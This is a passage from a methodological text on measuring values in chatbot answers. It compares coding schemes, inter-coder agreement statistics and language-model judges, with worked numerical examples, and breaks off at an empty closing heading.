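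The psycho-lexical approach builds a value list from vocabulary, on the assumption that people develop words for any value that matters to them. Traditionally, psychologists collect value words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and obscure terms, ask people to rate themselves or others on the rest, and use statistics to find which words go together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) automates these steps and applies them to text that models wrote. The researchers started with 1,183 value words and cut them to 123, keeping the more frequent word when two meant much the same. They then put 123 questions to 33 models, each under 21 instructions, scored the answers for every value, and looked for groups of values whose scores rose and fell together.

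They found five groups, which they named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The rationality group contains objectivity, logic, neutrality and reliance on evidence, which are hard to place among Schwartz's values. However, the groups may partly reflect the experiment's instructions. Twenty of the 21 instructions told the model to desire something in particular, and 19 of those came from Schwartz's list. On an index of statistical fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.9, the new system scored only 0.68. Schwartz's values did worse, with 0.56 for four broad groups and 0.23 for the ten basic values.

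### Stated and implied values

A word count can detect only what a text mentions, and it sometimes misses even that. Ye and colleagues give the example of a blogger who writes happily about a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. Achievement is clearly important to this person, but those remarks contain no words from the standard list for achievement. The words "friendly" and "goal" do appear in the post, but they describe the student at the next desk. The blogger also picks up some money, which the word list counts towards power.

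Advice often implies values without naming them. If someone complains that their job doesn't match their role, a chatbot might suggest reshaping the role or using the mismatch to learn new skills. Huang and colleagues would label the first suggestion as personal agency and the second as professional growth, even if the answer uses neither term. For users, they counted only stated values, partly to protect users' privacy. If a user choosing between a resort and a campsite mentions prices and says that a reunion should strengthen family bonds, the coder records family bonds but does not infer a concern for poorer relatives.

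Under these rules, 1.4 percent of conversations contained no values from Claude, while 54.9 percent contained none from the user. Much of that gap must come from the rules, but users also have less opportunity to express values in a short request than Claude has in a page-long reply, so the two figures are not a sound comparison between people and Claude.

Counting only stated values makes labels easier to check, because a coder can point to the words. It also misses most of the values conveyed in advice, since an answer can steer someone towards a choice without naming a reason. But inferring unstated values makes labels depend more on the coder's judgment. Friedman and colleagues treat the values they extract as plausible implications of a text and warn against attributing them to its author. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two approaches by marking each label as stated or implied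 and reporting both totals.

### Presence, stance, intensity and rank

The simplest scheme records whether a value is present or absent in an answer. These labels are quick to make and easy to turn into a prevalence, but they don't capture emphasis. An answer that mentions the user's parents in passing gets the same label as one in which all the advice centers on them.

A stance label also records whether a text supports or opposes something. Researchers usually apply it to a topic, as Bhatia and colleagues do, but it works for values too. Friedman and colleagues pair each text with a statement, such as "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns", and record whether the text resonates with it, contradicts it or is neutral.

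To measure intensity, a coder rates the answer on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 6 or −10 to 10. But coders use scales differently. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate texts from −10 to 10 on Schwartz's values, using 10,000 texts for each value. They compared these ratings with scores they calculated from rankings, in which the models only had to put texts in order.

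| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Texts whose score was positive from one model and negative from another | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the instructions | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on whether a text supports or opposes the value | 82.5% | 86.8% |

To score a new answer, a language model ranks it together with five reference texts, from most supportive of the value to most opposed. The reference texts already have scores, which Kim and colleagues calculated from many earlier rankings. The process runs three times with different reference texts. A statistical formula called the Plackett–Luce model then finds the score that makes the observed rankings most likely. It gives the probability of a ranking *π* of *k* texts with scores *θ* as:

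$$P(\pi\mid\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

The formula models a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the top text, then the next from those that remain, and so on. At each step, a text's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its score. For three texts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring text comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 67 percent. The middle one then beats the last with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent. The probability that the judge ranks all three in order of score is therefore about 49 percent.

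In a check with 25 people, the scores of the reference texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four individual models. Ranking is clearly better than rating, but different models still produce scores with opposite signs on 29 percent of texts, so the method can't support fine distinctions. The scores also depend on the reference texts. Long, balanced advice may be hard to rank against short statements that take one side.

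### Splitting a text into perceptions

Ye and colleagues used a language-model method called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) on blogs. It splits a text into perceptions, which are short statements of how the author sees something, and scores each one separately. Each perception should express one of the author's values, contain only one idea and make sense by itself. Together, they should cover everything in the text that involves values. A passage about returning to a religious community might yield "feeling happy to meet old classmates again" and "appreciation for a teacher".

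A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, takes each perception *s* and each value *v<sub>i</sub>* and estimates whether they are related. If the probability is above 0.5, it goes on to estimate whether the perception supports or opposes the value, or could do either. The score is the difference between two probabilities:

$$w_i=p(\text{support}\mid v_i,s)-p(\text{oppose}\mid v_i,s)$$

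If "either" is the most likely option, the perception gets no score for that value. The final score for a value is the average over the perceptions that have one. Because the value's name is part of the model's input, researchers can measure any value, including ones outside Schwartz's list.

The parts of the method work fairly well. Four trained annotators examined 88 perceptions from 20 blog passages and judged that about 90 percent expressed a value and described the author accurately. The scoring model was tested on 200 questionnaire items about values that were not in its training data, and it identified relevance correctly 90 percent of the time and direction 91.5 percent of the time. Questionnaire items are short and clear, though, so accuracy on chatbot answers may be lower.

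Averaging can hide variation here too. When Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 17 language models, every model opposed conformity overall, yet 634 of the 2,232 perceptions about conformity, or 28 percent, supported it. Because GPV keeps the individual perceptions, a researcher can check which questions produced them.

### Labels from readers' own values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, doubt that annotators can identify values reliably just by reading. They took texts from two existing datasets with value labels, asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and had the same people fill in a questionnaire about their values. They reasoned that if a text expressed benevolence, people who value benevolence should identify with it more than others do. Only 5 percent of the texts from one dataset and 10 percent from the other passed this test.

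They therefore built a new test without annotators' labels. It contains 104 questions, taken from an advice column, a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots, each with five replies that GPT-4o wrote. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, on a six-point scale. The researchers linked a reply to a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the raters' questionnaire scores for that value, either above 0.3 or below -0.3. They found 549 such links to Schwartz's ten values. Models take the test by rating the same replies.

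Some of the individual links between replies and values are probably accidents. With 46 raters, a correlation above 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4 percent of the time. Pairing 520 replies with ten values gives 5,200 pairs, so more than 200 would have passed that threshold even if the ratings had nothing to do with values. The researchers do report, however, that models answered the items for each value consistently.

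The method also measures which readers identify with a text, rather than which values the text expresses. Suppose a reply says that you should look after your parents when they are ill. Almost everyone would agree, including people with low scores for benevolence, so the ratings would hardly correlate with benevolence. The reply would get no benevolence label even though it is entirely about caring for one's parents. The low pass rates of 5 and 10 percent are therefore weaker evidence against annotators than they first appear. Readers' ratings are useful for predicting who will identify with an answer, but coders are better placed to record which considerations it contains.

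### One answer under four schemes

The invented reply about the job offer shows how much the choice of scheme matters. The reply leaned towards taking the job if someone nearby could help the parents. The codings below are illustrations, and their scores are invented.

Under the 19-value scheme, the first sentence attains personal security, whose definition includes a secure income. The second is about helping one's parents, which is "benevolence: caring", arguably constrained because the years for helping are limited. The question about the parents' wishes fits best under "conformity: interpersonal", which covers respect for elders, though another coder might choose caring. No value fits the admission of uncertainty, since Schwartz's humility is about not seeking attention and accepting one's place, not about the limits of one's knowledge. The suggestion of regular visits attains caring,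 and the last sentence attains "self-direction: action", the freedom to make one's own choices.

A coder using open labels might list financial security, care for parents, respect for parents' wishes, epistemic humility, prudence, personal autonomy and reassurance, and might well add helpfulness and clarity.

Suppose that under GPV, the perception that a cushion matters scores 0.89 for security, and the perception that the decision belongs to the user scores 0.93 for self-direction. Three perceptions are relevant to benevolence. The one about the limited years scores 0.88 and the one about asking the parents scores 0.80. The third, that moving away is acceptable if someone else can help, is ambiguous and scores only 0.25. The average for benevolence is 0.64.

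Suppose VALUEFLOW's judge ranks the whole answer against benevolence texts scored −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and places it between the top two. Its benevolence score would then be around 6. If the judge places it between the texts scored 0 and 4 for both security and self-direction, its scores for those two values would each be around 2.

| What the answer considers | 19 values, by sentence | Open labels | GPV | VALUEFLOW |
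|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Personal security, 1 of 6 sentences | Financial security, prudence | Security 0.89 | Security 2 |
| The parents' needs | Caring, 2 of 6 | Care for parents | Benevolence 0.64 | Benevolence 6 |
| The parents' wishes | Interpersonal conformity, 1 of 6 | Respect for parents' wishes | Part of benevolence | Part of benevolence |
| The user's choice | Self-direction, 1 of 6 | Personal autonomy | Self-direction 0.93 | Self-direction 2 |
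| The limits of its knowledge | No label | Epistemic humility | No score | No score |

Care for the parents ranks first under the sentence codes and VALUEFLOW, but last of the three under GPV. Sentence codes give more weight to values that are repeated, while GPV averages over every perception that concerns a value. Under GPV, a value that appears once without reservation can therefore score higher than one that the answer discusses at length and then qualifies. The open labels are not ranked, and only they record the assistant's honesty about what it doesn't know. GPV could include honesty, but only if the researchers thought to add it to the list.

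If an update made the model stop admitting uncertainty but left the rest of the answer alone, only the open labels would change. If the update instead removed the condition about someone nearby, so that the model simply recommended the job, the open labels might stay the same while the GPV and VALUEFLOW scores for benevolence fell.

### Whether clarity and brevity are values

Huang and colleagues recorded clarity in 16.6 percent of conversations, behind only helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Thoroughness came fifth. Most of these top values are on the list because they chose to count service values.

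Their definition gives a reason to include clarity, since a preference for clear answers guides what a model writes. That preference can also conflict with other considerations. A doctor who explains a diagnosis plainly may have to leave out some of the uncertainty, and choosing to do so is a judgement about what the patient needs. But a coder who labels a tidy explanation of a spreadsheet formula "clarity" has recorded only that the answer was well written. A stricter codebook could allow the label only where the answer gives something up for clarity or explicitly recommends it.

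In Anthropic's data, brevity tended to appear alongside compliance, accommodation and respect for preferences, in conversations where Claude did just what the user asked. Short answers may therefore be a sign of deference. If so, separate labels for brevity and compliance would count the same tendency twice. A word count would also show whether a model has become terser, and it doesn't require a coder's judgement.

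Leaving such labels out altogether would also be risky, because a change in style can affect the advice. A model that starts giving shorter answers may drop its question about the parents. The safest approach is to record service values separately and report the profile with and without them.

### What merging labels loses

Researchers who use open labels have to merge them, because most are too rare to count. Three quarters of the labels that Huang and colleagues collected each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations, which is fewer than two in a set of 5,000. Near-synonyms also split the count for what is nearly the same value. "Clarity" and "clear communication" were both among the ten most common values that users expressed, and if a coder began to use one phrase more often in place of the other, the counts would change even if the values had not.

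But labels that look alike can refer to different things. In the same study, personal autonomy was an individual right, patient autonomy had ethical limits in health care, team autonomy concerned performance at work, and learner autonomy concerned a student's development. Suppose personal autonomy rises from 3 to 6 percent of conversations after an update, while patient autonomy falls from 6 to 3 percent. If the two never appear together, a merged label for autonomy stays at 9 percent even though the model now defers less to patients.

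Reducing value labels to a few axes loses more information than merging similar labels. The four axes that Anthropic derived from its 339 labels capture 15 percent of the variation between conversations, so a value could become much more or less common without noticeably changing the score on any axis. Researchers can undo a merge only if they keep the original labels. Anyone who suspects that "autonomy" hides two opposite trends can then split it back into those labels and count each one without relabeling the conversations.

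## Agreement between human coders

People who apply the same codebook to the same answers still label some of them differently. One coder might list prudence for the job-offer reply, while another lists only care for the parents. Researchers measure how often this happens by having two or more people label the same texts independently and comparing the results. Without that comparison, they cannot tell whether a change in how often prudence appears came from a new version of the model or from a new coder.

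### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two coders label the same way. It is easy to understand, but coders who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree very often when one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It suits two coders who each give every answer exactly one label, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as:

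$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_{c}p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>1c</sub>* and *p<sub>2c</sub>* are the shares of answers to which the two coders give label *c*. The chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both coders assigned labels at random while keeping those shares. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every answer, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

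Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two coders. Every answer needs the same number of labels, *n*, but different people can supply them. If *n<sub>ij</sub>* coders give label *j* to answer *i*, the agreement on that answer is the share of pairs of coders who match:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1),\qquad \kappa_F=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$$

*P̄* is the average of *P<sub>i</sub>* over all answers, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all labels that are *j*. If two of three coders mark a value and the third does not, one pair in three matches, so *P<sub>i</sub>* is 1/3.

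Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It allows any number of coders, gaps where a coder skipped an answer, and rating scales as well as categories. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average difference between labels that coders gave to the same answer, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For categories, the difference is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For ratings, researchers can square the difference, so that a 0 against a 6 counts 36 times as much as a 5 against a 6. Artstein and Poesio suggest in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted measures of this kind may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but warn that the weights make the result harder to interpret.

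The *Guide* treats a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong. A common minimum for alpha is 0.667. These thresholds are conventions, and the same coefficient can describe very different situations.

### When a value is rare

Suppose two coders read 1,000 answers and look for one value. Both mark it in 10 answers, each marks it alone in 10 more, and neither marks it in the remaining 970. They agree on 980 answers, or 98 percent. But each coder marks only 2 percent of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. The table compares this case with one where the value is common and percent agreement is the same.

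| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 970 | 490 |
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

When the value is rare, nearly all the agreement is on answers where it is absent. When one coder marks the value, the other marks it only half the time. A researcher who wanted to study the answers that express the value would have two lists of 20, with only 10 answers in common.

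Most values are rare. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, found loyalty towards friends in about 0.4 percent of 9,324 arguments. A coder who never marked this value would still match their final labels for it on more than 99 percent of the arguments.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label dominates, and use a measure whose chance term behaves differently. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of financial guidance from language models, uses the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which depends only on percent agreement and the number of categories *k*:

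$$\text{PABAK}=\frac{k\,p_o-1}{k-1}$$

Gwet's AC1, another alternative, assumes that chance agreement is low when nearly all labels are the same. Both measures reasonably summarize how often coders make the same decision. For a rare value, such as loyalty to friends, they are close to percent agreement and have the same weakness, because a high score may show little more than that the coders can recognize the many answers that don't mention the value.

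Kappa depends on very few answers here. In the example, 20 answers were marked by only one coder. If both coders had marked 5 of those, kappa would have risen from 0.49 to 0.66. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand relationships between people, reports that a few disagreements lowered alpha in the same way on one unbalanced dimension, where coders agreed 86 percent of the time. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

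### Several labels on one answer

Advice usually expresses several values, but the basic forms of kappa and alpha are designed for one label per item. Researchers often turn each value into a separate yes-or-no question and pool all the decisions. With a long list of values, this makes agreement look excellent. Suppose two coders each choose 5 of the 339 values in Anthropic's codebook for one answer and have only 2 in common. They still agree on 333 of the 339 decisions, or 98.2 percent. If they had no values in common, they would agree on 97.1 percent.

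Calculating a coefficient for each value separately avoids this, but an average of those coefficients can hide values on which coders barely agree. Researchers can also use alpha to compare whole sets of labels, with partial credit for overlap. The result then depends on how much credit they give, for example when one coder's list contains only some of the labels in the other's.

When coders choose their own passages, they may not mark the same text. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated agreement only for pairs of marked passages that shared at least half their words, so they did not count cases where one coder saw a value and the other saw none. Their coefficients therefore measure agreement about which value a passage expresses, not about whether it expresses one.

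### Agreement in practice

The 66 trained coders reached an alpha of 0.486 when labeling news articles and party manifestos with the 19 values. Merging the labels into Schwartz's ten basic values raised alpha to 0.546. Merging removes disagreements within a basic value, such as between personal and societal security, so most of the disagreement must have been between different basic values. With ten values, alpha ranged from 0.37 in the German group to 0.70 in the Greek one. Team size does not explain the range, since the six French coders reached 0.69 and the four Dutch coders reached 0.41.

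Alpha also stayed roughly stable in each group throughout the year of coding, despite regular meetings about difficult cases. Expertise may not help much either, as Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' alpha was only about 0.1 higher than other coders'.

Crowdworkers did about as well on short arguments, though with a different task. For each of 54 values, they answered yes or no to whether someone making the argument might justify it by saying, for example, that it is good to be honest or to have a safe country. The organisers chose 27 coders through trial tasks, and three coders labelled each argument. In the original collection of 5,270 arguments, alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. Coders sometimes confused values despite the descriptions, and labelling all 54 at once made the task harder. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later added 4,780 arguments, which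 13 of the same coders labelled, and checked 727 by hand, partly because some arguments named a value in their conclusion, which had confused people.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task. Twelve annotators, given definitions and examples, chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in short Russian texts. Each of the 1,000 texts received two labels, which matched 62.4 percent of the time (kappa = 0.582). These texts were probably easier to label than most, because the researchers had kept only texts on which two language models agreed.

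The lowest figure comes from the largest group of coders. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts on X express each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6. Participants practised on four posts with known answers, then had to get at least two of four test questions right to continue. Those who passed each rated 30 posts. When two people rated the same post, the rank correlation between their ratings averaged only 0.20. This measure can understate agreement. If each person sees only one value in a post, and not the same one, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If both rate every value 0, the post is left out of the calculation. The 0.20 is therefore not comparable with an alpha of 0.49, but it shows that people ordered the values in a post quite differently.

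These raters disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability. For each, one person's rating differed from the average of the others by at least 1.5 points. The gap was only 0.4 for personal security and about 0.7 for dominance and for resources. Rarity may explain some of those small gaps too, since two people who see no trace of a value both give it a 0. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All the raters saw concern for all people in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility, perhaps because it reminds readers not to judge others too quickly.

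The definitions Touché published for its competition indicate which other values its organisers expected coders to confuse. They distinguish achievement from power over resources by whether a text is about performance or wealth, and tolerance from concern by whether peace matters for the sake of harmony or to protect the weak. A single sentence can easily fit both values in either pair.

Coders in an older tradition label moral foundations, which are intuitions about matters such as care, fairness and loyalty. Some of their schemes distinguish virtues from vices, much as coders of Schwartz's values distinguish attained values from constrained ones. Scharfbillig and colleagues preferred Schwartz's list because it also covers goals that are not specifically moral, such as power, and because the evidence that moral foundations hold across cultures is more mixed. How well coders agree on moral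 foundations is therefore a poor guide to how well they would agree on the values in advice, where much of what matters, such as money or career success, is not explicitly moral.

Coders can read a text carefully and understand it, yet still disagree about the values it expresses. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators agreed well about the topic of a text but much less about its values, emotions and sentiment. Agreement about values was higher for *MAVEN* (2026), in which eight people scored 600 items, made up of images and text, on broad social values such as peace, equity and justice. Fleiss's kappa was between 0.76 and 0.88. The scoring form broke each value into 12 indicators, and coders marked whether the item supported or opposed each one. This breakdown may explain much of the high agreement, although the coders had probably also gained practice by checking other labels for the same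 benchmark.

### Coding blind and approving a label

The eight *MAVEN* coders worked blind, meaning they had to find the values in the text without seeing the labels a machine had already produced. Many studies instead show people a label that a model has proposed and ask whether it is acceptable. This is quicker, but it doesn't test whether people would find the same value on their own.

Several values can fit one answer, so a checker who sees "prudence" beside the job-offer reply may well approve it even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Seeing the label first may also make it more persuasive. And a checker who only approves or rejects proposals cannot report a value that the model missed, so a model that found only one obvious value in each answer could score close to 100 percent.

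A high approval rate also doesn't show that checkers agree about which labels are wrong. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three people judged whether values, rights and duties were relevant to 100 situations. Pairs of them gave the same verdict 90.3 percent of the time, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.073. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95 percent of the items, which would produce 90.5 percent agreement by chance. They agreed on 90.4 percent, so kappa was −0.011. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track harms from AI, kappa was exactly zero in some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same verdict, which makes observed agreement equal chance agreement whatever verdicts the other annotator gives.

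The approval rates of 98.8 percent for Huang and colleagues' labels and 92 percent for Bhatia and colleagues' are therefore not agreement coefficients. Two people who each approved 98.8 percent of labels at random would agree on 97.6 percent of them, and at 92 percent they would agree on 85.3 percent. Kappa would be about zero in both cases. An approval rate is still useful for estimating how many labels people find unacceptable.

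Agreement can't be calculated when only one person checks each label. For *Labels have Human Values* (2026), ten psychologists marked 3,000 machine-generated value labels as correct or wrong, but each checked a different tenth of the labels.

Chetvergov and colleagues had two annotators label texts without seeing the machine's label. At least one annotator chose the same label as the machine for 95 percent of the texts, but both did so for only 61.1 percent.

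### Disagreement as error or as information

Many researchers regard disagreement as error. They try to reduce it through training, then settle what remains by a vote or a ruling. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues combined their three coders' answers using MACE, a statistical method that gives more weight to the coders it estimates to be more reliable. Scharfbillig and colleagues had experienced curators decide. Some disagreement clearly is error. For example, the organisers of the original argument collection rejected 5 percent of the trial work because coders had ignored the instructions. Having one label per text also makes it easier to compare texts in nine languages.

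Epstein and colleagues argue that people see different values in the same post because they understand the post and the values differently, and that there is often no single correct label. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how much a person cared about the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's ratings, using their answers to 25 calibration questions. Its predictions correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings, compared with 0.29 for a model that predicted the group's consensus. The improvement suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic, but the improvement is small, and part of it may come from the extra training rather than from information about the individual.

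Scharfbillig and colleagues, by contrast, found only weak and unsystematic links between their coders' own values and the labels they chose. This may be because specialists who follow a detailed guide are better at setting aside their own priorities, but such links are also harder to detect among 66 coders than among 1,079. Scharfbillig and colleagues accept that disagreement partly reflects real ambiguity, and that curators may introduce their own bias. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues also warn in *Will Annotators Disagree?* that merging labels can hide useful information about where coders disagree.

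Coders may disagree because they label inconsistently or because they read the values differently. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking coders to label some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Coders who contradict their own earlier labels are adding noise. If coders repeat their earlier labels but still differ from one another, they probably read the values differently.

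### Effects on a measured shift

Random coding errors make a real shift look smaller. Suppose the true prevalence of a value doubles from 1 to 2 percent of answers. A coder who notices 80 percent of real cases and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other answers would record a rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, an increase of about 44 percent instead of 100 percent. At the original 1 percent prevalence, two such coders working independently would agree on 97.7 percent of answers, with a kappa of 0.35. Training that reduced their errors would bring the measured rise closer to the true one.

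When coders disagree because they really do read an answer differently, a majority vote can hide a shift between model versions or exaggerate it. Suppose ten coders read 100 answers from each of two versions. For each version, some coders see humility in 40 answers, and none see it in the other 60.

| Coders who see humility in each of the 40 answers | Prevalence by majority vote | Average share of coders who see it |
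|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 before, 6 of 10 after | 40% → 40% | 36% → 24% |
| 6 of 10 before, 4 of 10 after | 40% → 0% | 24% → 16% |

In the first row, humility has become much less obvious to readers, but the vote stays the same. In the second, a smaller change switches the vote from present to absent. Averaging over coders reflects both changes more accurately, but it requires many labels. With six coders, the estimated share who see a value in an answer that splits coders evenly has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so such shares are useful for averages over many answers but too imprecise to judge a single answer.

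A curator's ruling can also determine which value appears to change. The argument about getting children to school safely divided coders between universalism and societal security. Suppose a new model version makes arguments like this in an additional 10 percent of its answers. If the curator always chooses societal security, that value rises by 10 points and universalism stays the same. If the researchers instead keep both labels and the coders are evenly divided, each value rises by 5 points. Either result can be useful if the rule stays the same. But if the curator switches from universalism to societal security between the two versions, the measured values will shift even if the model has not changed.

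A change of coders can make a model's values seem to change. If coders who prize achievement label the old version's answers and coders who do not prize it label the new version's, achievement may seem to decline. Researchers can prevent this by giving every coder a random share of the answers from both versions and hiding which version wrote each one.

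## Language models as coders

A model judge is a language model that labels another model's answers. Judges can label hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people could read, and several of the studies described so far rely on them. Like human coders, judges make mistakes, but a single judge tends to repeat its mistakes throughout a dataset. In a team of 66 people, coders have different habits, so some of their mistakes cancel out.

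### From prompt to label

The researcher writes a prompt with the codebook, the answer to label and the required reply format. For the job-offer answer, the researcher might define prudence, ask whether the answer expresses it, and allow only "yes" or "no". A program usually sends each answer to the model in a separate call, so one label can't influence the next.

In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used a very simple prompt to have GPT-4.1 estimate, from comments by about 10,000 baseball fans, the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given their day at the ballpark. The model also had to give a confidence level and, in at most fifteen words, the strongest evidence, which makes a label easier for a person to check.

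A judge may not follow the codebook's definitions. Hong and colleagues cite research by Halterman and Keith, who found that when a definition differs from what a model learned in training, the model may label the familiar concept instead. For example, a judge that uses the everyday meaning of benevolence would also apply Schwartz's label to advice about helping strangers.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so researchers often run the same prompt several times. The baseball study ran the whole task three times, and 87 percent of the ratings were identical across the runs. This agreement shows only that the model is consistent. In every run, its ratings averaged about one point below the fans' own. Some of that gap isn't error, because a fan who enjoyed the day may still write about a problem with the parking.

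Researchers can also read the probabilities behind a label. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a researcher can record 0.6 instead of a plain yes. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 between two model versions then shows up in the average, although the chosen label is "yes" both times. On a numerical scale, the same idea gives a weighted score:

$$\bar s=\sum_{s} s\,P(s)$$

If a judge puts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on scores of 4, 5 and 6, its most likely score is 4, but its probability-weighted average is 4.7. According to Hong and colleagues, Licht and others (2025) found that models asked for a number favour a few values and avoid the ends of the scale. Weighting by probability partly corrected this, but it helped less with larger models, which put nearly all the probability on one score. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the share of repeated calls that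 return each label is a rough substitute.

### Judge error and prevalence

Two rates describe a judge that marks a value as present or absent. Sensitivity is the share of answers expressing the value that the judge marks. Specificity is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the true prevalence is *p*, then:

$$\text{observed prevalence}=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

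The hypothetical human coder who turned a true rise from 1 to 2 percent into a measured rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. At a true prevalence of 1 percent, a language model judge with the same rates would label 98.8 percent of all answers correctly, but 55 percent of the answers it flagged would be false positives.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem, an undercount. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check automated transaction agents, points out that a near-zero count from an insensitive judge gives almost no information about true prevalence. If a judge finds a fifth of the real cases and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 2 percent implies a true rate of 10 percent.

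If researchers know the two rates, they can solve the equation for *p*:

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{observed prevalence}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates both rates from answers that people have also labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different peer reviewers' points were similar. Its judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

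For rare values, the correction needs a very large human-labelled sample. To estimate a specificity of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need about 9,900 labelled answers that do not express the value. Small samples can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four prevalences corrected with it were negative.

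### When the judge's errors differ between models

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge labels one model's answers less accurately than another's. Suppose humility appears in 2 percent of each model's answers. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both models, but its specificity is 0.99 for the old model and 0.98 for the new one, because it sometimes labels the new model's polite phrasing as humility. The judge therefore labels 2.6 percent of the old model's answers and 3.6 percent of the new model's as showing humility. A researcher who corrects both figures with the old model's error rates gets 2 and 3.2 percent. The false difference grows from about 1 point to 1.2 because the correction divides it by 0.79, which is Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). A lower *J* would magnify the false difference more.

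*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger distortion on benchmark questions with known answers. Two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers. For one judge, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
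|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong answer. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A method that combines human and model labels got the direction right but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

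Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals. Similar values of *J* are reassuring but don't guarantee a sound comparison. In mathematics, the values of *J* were fairly close and the two models were practically tied, but correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, again with intervals that excluded zero.

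### Total evaluation error

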